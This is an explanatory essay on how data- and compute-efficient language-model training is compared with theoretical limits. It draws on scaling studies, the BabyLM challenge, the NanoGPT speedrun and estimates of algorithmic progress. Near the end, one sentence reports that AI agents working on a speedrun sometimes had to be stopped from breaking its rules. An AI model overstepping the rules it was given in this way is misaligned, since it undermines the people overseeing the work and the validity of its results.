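Larger tests have made the exponential claim look less general. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) trained models on image-caption pairs and found that the best amount of filtering depends on the compute budget. Short runs did best on a small, carefully filtered set. Longer runs had to repeat that set many times, and each repetition helped less, so a larger set of lower average quality eventually gave better results.

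## How far current systems are from a limit on data

A method that reaches a lower loss from the same data proves that earlier methods were not at the limit, even if its curve has the same slope as theirs. The improvement also shows the least they could have been from the limit. If the new method needs only a fifth of the text to reach the same loss, the old one used at least five times as much as necessary. A still better method could exist, so these experiments can't measure the full distance to the limit.

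A limit on data does not restrict computation, so the cleanest test fixes the text and leaves compute unlimited. Developers had little reason to work this way while fresh text was plentiful, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pre-training (the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) grows fourfold a year.

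### More computation on the same text

Kim and colleagues trained their models on only 200 million tokens of web text. The obvious ways to use more compute on a fixed text are to train on it repeatedly and to enlarge the model. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises work by Muennighoff and colleagues showing that up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. After more passes, models start to memorise the text, and their loss on new text eventually rises. Kim and colleagues chose the best number of passes for each model size, but their model with 1.4 billion parameters still did worse than the one with 600 million. The lowest loss from this standard recipe was 3.75 nats.

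The first improvement was stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising, and the largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. With this change the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.43 nats as model size increases without limit.

Their second improvement was to average the outputs of several networks, each trained separately from different random weights and with the text in a different order. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters reached a lower loss than the one predicted for a single network of unlimited size. Large ensembles worked best when each member had overfitted somewhat. Kim and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks pick up different features of the same text. Averaging also brings the method a little closer to that of the Bayes-optimal student in the teacher problems, who averages over all possible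 teachers.

The standard recipe would need 2.09 times as much text to match the study's best single model, and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Extrapolating to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models gives a loss of 3.17 nats, which the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. At least 73% of the text the standard recipe would need is therefore unnecessary, or 81% if the extrapolation is right.

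Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues also trained a single student with 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. The student's loss was 3.36 nats, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained directly on the original text. A network of that size can evidently represent a much better predictor than direct training finds, so size was not what limited the directly trained model. Even a single teacher no larger than the student lowered the student's loss to about 3.43, although the generated text contained no information from outside the original 200 million tokens.

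Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens. The data exponents for the standard, regularised and ensemble recipes were all between 0.23 and 0.24, which would make the saving about the same at every scale. One would expect this if the standard recipe had the right exponent but wasted a fixed share of its data. However, each fit uses only four points to estimate three constants, and for two of the recipes the points are themselves extrapolations. Commercial models train on roughly 10,000 times as much text, and nobody has tested whether the saving persists at that scale.

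### Contests and baselines

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest on the same question. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. In the track with almost no limit on computation, the record fell from 3.402 nats on 26 February 2026 to 3.001 on 23 April. The first entry already used strong weight decay. Later entrants trained larger ensembles, taught each member partly to match the previous one, passed the text through some layers several times, and made many small changes to the architecture. The April record used about 350 times as much GPU time as the first entry. If the loss on this text follows a curve like the ones Kim and colleagues fitted, the improvement is equivalent to having three to four times as much data.

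Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, then reached 2.987 nats in the same setting with a total of 960 passes. They trained five networks and saved a copy of each after every two passes, rather than training every member of the ensemble from the start. After saving each copy, they raised the learning rate again, which pushed the network towards a different solution. Most copies also learned to match the probabilities of the previous copy. Finally, they weighted each copy by how much it improved the ensemble's predictions on a small extra set of text. Using this extra text means the data were not strictly fixed, though a few hundred weights can't absorb much information.

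Mandal and colleagues report that their method is 12.9 times as data-efficient as the training recipe of nanochat, an open-source project. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 5.17-fold saving, because Kim and colleagues compared their methods with a recipe whose number of passes and model size they had already tuned. Mandal and colleagues' baseline, an average of eight separately trained models, was already about 10 times as data-efficient as nanochat.

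A weak baseline can make a method look much better than it is. Kim and colleagues report a 17.5-fold saving in data on mathematical text, where eight models that continued training on 4 billion tokens beat one that had used 73 billion. But the 73-billion-token run used another group's default settings. On the 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the average test score from 30.6% to 34.5%, so part of the saving came from better settings.

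Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar problem in comparisons with diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Earlier researchers had found that diffusion models learn more from limited text than models that predict the next token. With the usual weight decay, Xu and colleagues found the same. At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 nats and the next-token model had a loss of 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42 respectively. The diffusion figures are only upper bounds on the true loss, so Xu and colleagues call the two kinds of model comparable. Most of the diffusion models' apparent advantage had come from poor regularisation of the next-token models.

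Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to also predict the next token from text with random tokens hidden. This helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data, on top of the gain from strong weight decay. Bigger models, which are more prone to memorising, gained more. Nobody has shown that this gain would persist in a large ensemble, so multiplying it by the 5.17-fold saving would be unjustified.

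Some reported data savings don't count towards the gap, because they rely on outside knowledge. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports savings of 1.48-fold to 1.80-fold from training on 200 million real tokens along with many machine-written rephrasings of them. The model that wrote the rephrasings had itself trained on other text, which may account for part of the benefit. This may be a very good way to get more out of a small collection of text, but we can learn little from it about the limit for a learner that has only that collection.

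The experiments that keep the data fixed show that, at small scale, current systems use at least three or four times as much data as necessary. These experiments all use transformers and gradient descent, so the gap could be much larger if a learner built on other principles can manage with even less data.

### Children and language models

The usual reason for suspecting a much larger gap is that people learn language from far less data. A child encounters about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), while Llama 3, a family of open models from 2024, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The ratio is about 150,000, or somewhat less after converting tokens to words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* gives a lower ratio for typical language models, three or four orders of magnitude, and adds that the models still do worse than people on many tests.

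These ratios don't measure data efficiency, because the two learners end up with different abilities. Llama 3 can write in many languages and recall far more facts than any 13-year-old. A fair ratio would compare the data each learner needs to reach the same ability, and many of those 15 trillion tokens may be unnecessary for matching what a child can do.

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, comes closer to a fair comparison by testing what models can learn from 100 million words, or from 10 million in a smaller track. It only partly tests the limit on data, because models in both tracks may now go over a full-sized collection at most 10 times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers set this cap because more passes had improved results the year before, which favoured teams with more computing power, and because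 children don't hear the same material dozens of times.

The 2025 baselines included the previous year's winning design, and some entries trained on 10 million words beat them. Many teams presented the training text in a planned order, like a school curriculum, but changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that the winner on language tasks in the small track was a model that fills in hidden words and adjusts which words to hide as it learns. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 round.

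Models trained on this little text learn a good deal of grammar. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the first round that a human-sized collection of text is enough to learn robust linguistic generalisations, though models don't yet learn them in the way children plausibly do. Charpentier and colleagues hoped to use simple prompts in place of some tests that require extra training, but found that the models had seen too little text to learn reliably from a prompt. They cite evidence that the internal mechanism for learning from a prompt appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The gap between children and models is probably much smaller for grammar than for learning a new task from a few examples.

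### Whether the comparison is fair

Children start with brains shaped by evolution, not with random weights, and enough prior knowledge can replace any amount of data. But the human genome contains at most about 0.8 gigabytes of information, which has to specify the whole body, and languages change too quickly for genes to encode English words. Evolution could have supplied good ways of learning, but each child has to learn English from experience. The comparison therefore suggests that a fairly compact body of prior knowledge makes it possible to learn from 100 million words, and perhaps researchers could give a machine something equivalent. It doesn't prove that a learner without this inheritance could manage with that much language.

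Children also see, touch and move things while people talk to them, and a word count leaves this out. Part of the apparent gap between children and models therefore comes from extra data. Vision can't be the whole explanation, since children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, though they still have touch, hearing and movement. Adding pictures has not closed the gap for models. No entry in the 2024 round of BabyLM beat the baselines for learning from text and images together, and Charpentier and colleagues report that such models remained hard to train in 2025. Current methods may just fail to make good use of images. Because children learn from more than words, comparing them with models doesn't show how much anyone could learn from 100 million words of text alone.

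People can choose what to look at and ask about, which can greatly reduce the data they need, so a limit for passive learners doesn't apply to people who learn this way. For example, locating a threshold on a line segment to within a thousandth of its length takes about 1,000 labels at random points, but only about 10 if the learner chooses the points, because each answer halves the remaining range.

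BabyLM's interaction track, new in 2025, lets models learn from a larger teacher model's tailored feedback. Even with this help, models generally did worse than those in the track with 100 million words of ordinary text. The methods are new, so this is weak evidence about how much a learner could gain by asking good questions. Children's advantage over models may still come partly from choosing better data, and that part wouldn't show that models waste the data they get.

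The most serious objection is that people are worse than language models at next-token prediction, the skill that scaling curves measure. A child who understands a story after 100 million words would not necessarily have a low loss on its text, because a low loss also requires well-calibrated probabilities for spelling, punctuation and common phrases. Nobody has shown that any learner with a child's experience could reach a lower loss than the best models trained on the same number of words.

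The remaining evidence concerns abilities. People learn to reason about unfamiliar situations and follow new instructions after meeting far less language than current models need, even allowing for people's richer experience. A machine that could do the same could presumably also learn word frequencies and common phrases, since simple statistics capture these easily. It might then reach a lower loss than current models, but nobody has built such a machine, so the evidence doesn't establish that it would.

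### Whether people are near a limit themselves

An animal that needs many encounters to recognise a predator may not survive them, so evolution has favoured quick learners for hundreds of millions of years. One view is that the human brain may therefore be near a natural limit on how much a learner can extract from its experience, and that machines might match people but not greatly exceed them.

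This is only a weak reason to doubt that enormous improvements on human learning are possible. Evolution selected for survival, not for learning in general, and language is a recent use of much older brain structures. Brains also have to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and they can't go over the same 100 million words hundreds of times without error. A limit set by data alone would hold even for a learner with unlimited computation and memory, which brains lack. People also differ greatly in how quickly they learn a new language or a branch of mathematics, so most can't be at the limit for those tasks unless their relevant prior knowledge differs just as much.

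Even if people learn from close to the minimum data possible for learners with their prior knowledge and experience, today's models would still need much more than that minimum for many abilities.

### The entropy of text as a floor

A model can be close to the irreducible loss and still use data wastefully. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the data term for a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens is 0.163 nats. If an ideal learner needed only a tenth as much text at every scale, its data term at 1.4 trillion tokens would be 0.086 nats. The ordinary model would then be only 0.08 nats above the limit on data, about 4% of its total loss. If both trained on a thousand times more text, the gap would shrink to about 0.01 nats, although the ordinary model would still need ten times as much text as the ideal learner to reach the same loss.

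Conversely, a model could be far above the irreducible loss and already at the limit for its data. The lowest loss that Kim and colleagues extrapolated for 200 million tokens is 3.17 nats, more than a nat above their estimates of the irreducible loss. A better learner might remove much of that excess, but 200 million tokens leave out most facts about the world, and no learner can work out an arbitrary fact that its data and prior knowledge don't contain.

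The irreducible loss is uncertain. Kim and colleagues' curves level off between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. They note that the three recipes should share a floor, equal to the entropy of text, if each would become Bayes-optimal with unlimited data and compute. The close agreement between the estimates is weak evidence for a shared floor, because they come from only an eightfold range of data. Over that range, a curve with a floor of 1.92 nats and an exponent of 0.235 is hard to distinguish from one with a floor of 2.20 nats and an exponent of one third. If both curves start at 3.17 nats and meet again at the end of the range, they differ by only about 0.01 nats in between. Changing only the random seed moved some of Kim and colleagues' extrapolated losses by up to 0.02 nats.

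Estimates from other texts can't settle the matter, because text has no single entropy. In an essay on what makes scaling work, the machine-learning practitioner Beren notes that good models often have a lower loss on difficult mathematics and code than on ordinary web pages. A reader who understands a proof can predict much of it, while a blogger may change the subject or name a friend for no apparent reason. Adding code to a collection can therefore lower its loss floor without improving learning. The floor per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so the 1.69 and 1.82 nats estimated from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs aren't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' figures.

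Older estimates are no more precise. In 1951 Shannon had people guess the next letter of printed English and estimated its entropy at between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. At four characters per token, that is roughly 1.7 to 3.6 nats per token. The range is wide partly because people's errors come from their own limitations as well as the randomness of the text.

Better models can lower the upper end of an estimated range for a text source's entropy, because a model's average loss on that source is never below the entropy. They can't raise the lower end, because a passage that no known model can predict might still follow an undiscovered rule, just as the output of a good pseudorandom generator follows a rule but looks random. For a model whose loss is 1.94 nats, the two floors estimated from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs leave either 0.25 or 0.12 nats to remove, a twofold difference.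 Neither figure measures how much less text a better learner would have needed to reach the same loss.

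## How far current systems are from a limit on computation

Nobody knows the minimum number of operations a learner needs to reach a given loss on natural text. But as with data, if a later method reaches the same loss with less compute, earlier methods wasted at least the difference.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The fullest public record of such savings comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Unlike Q Labs' contest, it gives entrants plenty of text but little time. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the organisers' description from early 2025, entrants use eight H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 nats on unseen web text. They may change the architecture, optimiser, batch size and context length, but not the training text or how it is split into tokens. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough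 runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

The first entry, from May 2024, was Andrej Karpathy's 45-minute reproduction of GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. By January 2025 the record was just under three minutes. It stayed near there until July and then fell by another 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. In May 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a time of 81.2 seconds, about 33 times faster than the first entry.

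Five of the largest early steps together made training five times faster:

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|
| Better learning rate and a newer way to represent word order | 45 | 31.4 |
| The Muon optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 |
| Newer details of the architecture and starting weights | 22.3 | 15.2 |
| Extra connections that skip layers, and smaller changes | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| Longer context, with each token attending to only part of it | 7.2 | 5.0 |

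Muon was new, but most of the early changes were not. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing techniques made it a further 3.0 times faster, and inventions a further 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

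The 33-fold gain therefore doesn't show how wasteful the best systems of 2024 were, because their developers may already have used many of the same techniques. Progress after the catch-up period is more informative. From February 2025 to May 2026, the record fell from 180 seconds to 81, a factor of 2.2, or about 1.8 per year.

### Better learning or faster hardware

In the speedrun, most of the reduction in training time came from networks learning from less text. Between the first entry and early 2025, the time fell 15-fold, and the number of training tokens needed to reach the same loss fell 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Doing the same arithmetic faster on the GPUs would also have shortened training, but that would not be evidence about a limit measured in operations.

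*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to Gundlach and colleagues' paper, reaches a similar conclusion for the whole contest. The number of operations fell almost as much as the time, leaving a factor of only about 1.1 for better use of the hardware. The operation counts are rough, because AI assistants estimated them from the contest's records. Three early records mainly changed how the GPUs ran an existing method, by sharing out the optimiser's work, upgrading the software and storing some numbers with fewer bits. Together they saved a factor of 1.33. If the overall figure of 1.1 is right, other changes must have used the hardware less efficiently.

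Some of the gain may also come from the target becoming easier to reach. Entrants can choose how much preceding text the model sees when they measure its loss, and one record-setting entry used a context of about 64,000 tokens, up from 1,024. More context makes text more predictable, so the later models could reach 3.28 nats without learning the language quite as well.

The organisers do rule out changing the tokenizer, which also changes the target. An entrant reached 2.77 minutes in January 2025, faster than the official record at the time, by using a tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the size. Each new token covered about as much text as an old one. The smaller vocabulary saved parameters and arithmetic, but the run learned no more from its data than earlier runs had.

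A saving on a model with 124 million parameters might disappear on a larger one. In October 2024 the organisers applied their recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. The recipe therefore cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, whereas at the original size it was three to four times as fast as the baseline. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds broadly similar gains at both sizes, slightly larger for the small model. None of the changes clearly has an advantage that grows with scale, so the speedrun mostly provides evidence about coefficients.

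### Whether the speedrun is close to its limit

djdumpling and two classmates tried a couple of dozen changes before they found the one that set their record. Several alternative optimisers failed because they rely on slow running averages, which need more than the roughly 1,500 steps of a speedrun to become useful. Halving the width of one kind of layer saved about 13 seconds but raised the loss by 0.04 nats. A schedule that lengthened the text sequences during training made each step faster, but the software had to recompile the network at each stage and lost more time than it gained.

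An attention layer's output partly repeats information about the current token that the network already has. The successful change subtracts some of this repetition, and each attention head learns how much to subtract. It added only 36 parameters and lowered the loss enough to cut 30 of the 1,440 scheduled steps, which saved about 0.6 seconds. A run with the same steps cut but without the change missed the target.

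djdumpling concludes that the existing recipe is very hard to improve along the lines that earlier entrants had explored, but that new lines remain. This seems a fair reading. A recipe in which every small adjustment makes things worse is at a local optimum, and a quite different recipe could still be much better. The rules make the search narrower still, since a method that needs ten minutes to get going can't win a contest that takes 81 seconds, even if it would save a great deal in a month-long training run.

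### Estimates of yearly progress

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) also estimates efficiency gains, but across the whole field. It replaces N and D in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with an "effective" model size and an "effective" amount of data, both of which grow exponentially with the year, and fits the result to language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. Because the exponents stay fixed, the formula treats progress as a compute multiplier that is the same at every scale.

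When a newer method has a steeper curve, as transformers do compared with LSTMs, no single multiplier exists. The estimate depends on the level of performance at which researchers compare the methods. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* makes this point about an earlier study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold. With an easier target, the old methods can catch up by using a little more compute, so progress looks slow. With a hard enough target, they might need an arbitrarily large amount, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

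More recent estimates are often higher. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly later developers cut the compute needed to match a capability already reached. The estimate includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

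Costs in dollars also fall because chips give more operations per dollar. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that reaching GPT-2's average score on 22 tests cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that chips in 2024 already gave about 11 times as many operations per dollar as those of 2019. Dividing the fall in cost by 11 leaves a factor of about 54 over seven years, or 1.8 a year, and part of that comes from better training text.

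| Estimate | Period | Yearly factor | What it includes besides better learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun, in operations | 2019–2026 | 1.6 | little, since text and model size are fixed |
| Speedrun plus better use of data | 2019–2026 | 2.2 | better text and a better choice of how much to use |
| Karpathy's cost of matching GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 2.5 | cheaper hardware and better text |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | about 3 | better text |
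| MIRI | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | better text and post-training |

The speedrun's figure of 1.6-fold a year spreads its roughly 30-fold gain over seven years, because the first entry was close to GPT-2's 2019 design. Spread over the two years of the contest, the gain is more than fivefold a year. The lower figure better suits the field as a whole, since much of the contest consisted of adopting older discoveries. It matches Gundlach and colleagues' result for models of a similar scale, but partly by luck. For 2019 to 2023, the only years that both cover, the two methods give total gains of 6.8-fold and 2.9-fold.

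Another Epoch AI estimate, from December 2025, was about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes such uncertainty to limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and reports that relaxing some of these assumptions can change the answer almost tenfold.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares Ho and colleagues' estimate with two others. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4x a year, and a study of open-model prices found about 3x a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price study tracked what it costs to use a model rather than the compute needed to train one.

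### Which gains count towards a limit

A developer who replaces ordinary web pages with well-written explanations may reach the same test score with far less compute, even if the learner itself has not improved. Epoch AI suspects that most software progress may come from better data. If so, much of a threefold or sixtyfold yearly gain would be no evidence of how far learners are from the limit on fixed data.

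GPT-2 shows how hard it is to isolate the gain from better data. Karpathy's small reproduction matched its score on a common-sense test using under 10 billion tokens, while the original may have used about 100 billion. But OpenAI probably repeated a much smaller collection many times, so part of the saving came from using fresh text rather than better text. The newer text may also have resembled the test more closely. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates the gain from data quality itself at a factor of two to four.

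MIRI's higher figures have further problems. A recent small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model isn't counted in the small model's total. Recent models may also have been trained on more material like the tests, and many work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. All of this reduces the compute needed to train the later model, but it doesn't show that a learner starting from the same text could have managed with a sixtieth of the compute.

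Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates the compute in a scaling law from the energy and time needed to supply it. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better scheduling all reduce the energy or time needed for the same compute. But Lu measures compute against a hypothetical dense network, in which every parameter works on every token. If a sparse network reaches the same loss with fewer operations, Lu therefore treats the saving as a more efficient way to supply compute instead of better learning. That saving should count when comparing current systems with a limit measured in operations, because the learner does less arithmetic.

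After these adjustments, the best-supported estimate of improvement on fixed text is about 1.6 to 1.8 times a year at small scale. Larger models may have gained more or less. The leading developers generally don't publish loss curves or training compute for their closed models, so public estimates rely on open models, older systems and contests like the speedrun. Outsiders can't tell how much of the known waste these developers have already removed.

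### The brain as a yardstick

The human brain is a reason to think that much larger reductions in computation may be possible. Estimates of its computing power, which convert nerve cell activity into arithmetic operations, commonly range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. At 10^15 operations a second, a brain would perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in twenty years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 operations, or about 800 times as many.

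The ratio depends almost entirely on the estimate for the brain. If a brain performs 10^13 operations a second, training Grok 4 took about 80,000 times as much computation as a brain performs in twenty years. If it performs 10^17, the factor is only 8. Models train on four or five orders of magnitude more words than children encounter, so the gap in computation is probably much smaller than the gap in text. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second uses about 4 × 10^15 operations for each of the 100 million words that a child encounters by the age of 13. A network with 400 billion parameters uses about 2.4 × 10^12 per training token, by the 6ND rule. People seem to learn from so little text partly because their brains do far more computation per word, although most of that computation goes into seeing, moving and other tasks.

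None of these ratios measures the distance to a limit. As in the comparison of word counts, people and models end up with different abilities, and people start with what evolution gave them. A nerve cell doesn't perform floating-point arithmetic, and a computer might need many more operations to imitate it than to do the same job another way. People could probably learn the same things with less computation, in which case the distance to the limit is greater than any comparison with the brain suggests.

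Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much AI software could improve in total, starting from a comparison of human learning with AI training. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations and assumes that training GPT-6, which did not exist when the note appeared in March 2025, would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both, the brain is five orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for gains beyond the brain's efficiency, for a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

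The reasons for the second step are plausible. People spend little of their lives in concentrated study, evolution is a blind search, brains must satisfy biological constraints, and some people learn much faster than others. But it is hard to derive a particular number from these observations, and Forethought calls the whole estimate rough. The estimate also includes better training data, so it does not measure the distance from a limit on fixed data.

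The first step depends heavily on the assumed size of GPT-6. Using the figure for Grok 4 instead shrinks the gap between the model and the brain from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7, and the total becomes roughly 7 to 13. Uncertainty about the brain could shift either range by another two orders of magnitude in each direction. If the method is sound, it probably shows only that the room for improvement is large, perhaps a million times or more.

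### What a limit means for self-improvement

If AI systems can do AI research, better software could make them better researchers, which could lead to still better software, all on the same chips. Barak and Edelman argue that a limit on learning would cause diminishing returns from this feedback. The usual reply is that the limit exists but is far away. If twelve orders of magnitude of improvement remain, improving by a factor of 3 a year would take about 25 years to reach the limit, and the feedback could make progress much faster for most of that distance.

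A limit determines where the process ends, while its speed along the way depends on how much research each further gain requires. METR (2026) uses a standard economic model for this in a study from July:

(dA/dt)/A = R × A^(-β)

A is the efficiency of the software and R is the amount of research per unit of time. The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. If β is zero, each 1% gain takes the same amount of research however efficient the software already is. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency doubles the research needed for the next 1% gain.

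If AI systems do all the research, and doubling their efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then R is proportional to A and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). Progress then speeds up as the software improves if β is below 1. If β is above 1, progress slows down, even when the limit is a trillionfold away. Near the limit, β must rise above 1 because each further 1% becomes harder and finally impossible. The dispute therefore depends on the value of β over the next few orders of magnitude.

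METR's evidence from the speedrun favours a low value of β, at least locally. Two of the most active contributors estimated that they spent about 142 hours on six records, which together reduced the time by 9.8%. A language model estimated the effort behind the other records from their code and discussions, and METR scaled these estimates up to match the contributors' own. By these estimates, each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, with no clear increase as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The effort per 1% gain stayed roughly constant while the speed doubled, which means that β is close to zero.

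METR doubts, with good reason, that this would hold over a wider range. The figure leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas, as well as the work behind papers that inspired some records. The contributors said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, while their tools and intuition were getting better. Entrants, including djdumpling's team, now also use AI systems to suggest changes. The total amount of research can therefore rise even if the number of human hours stays steady.

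Research on the speedrun is also unusually fast and cheap. A full test takes under two minutes, and each of the two contributors spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records. One of them said that ideas, not compute, were the bottleneck. METR points out that developers of the largest models may have to spend millions of dollars on training before learning whether a new method works. If experiments are the bottleneck there, doubling the number of AI researchers on the same chips won't double R. A useful measurement of β would have to count experiments as well as labour and follow both through several doublings of efficiency at close to commercial scale, but no such data are public.

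Even a measured rise in β would be hard to interpret. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) surveyed families of algorithms from across computer science. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of those already known, and both rates fell in later decades. They may have fallen partly because some algorithms had reached a proven optimum and could not be improved further, and partly because researchers had found the easy improvements first and left the harder ones. Nobody has proved what the optimum is for learning from text, so researchers cannot use it to tell these explanations apart.

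AI systems made little progress on this research when METR tested them without human help. METR had six models work on the speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for running the model and its experiments. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5% and 1% faster. METR's estimates imply that the same money spent on human researchers would make it about 4% faster. Two older models produced no speedup that held up on retesting. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the best models' ideas good enough to adopt but described most of them as minor adjustments to settings.

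METR thinks its setup wasted money, because experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. The models also worked without human help. Prime Intellect, which ran Codex and Claude agents on a related speedrun, intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on their work but sometimes to stop them breaking the rules or focusing too much on one method. People working with AI may be much more productive than either alone. Anthropic's staff reported roughly a fourfold gain from one of its 2026 models, though such self-reports are unreliable and don't show how much harder the next gain will be.
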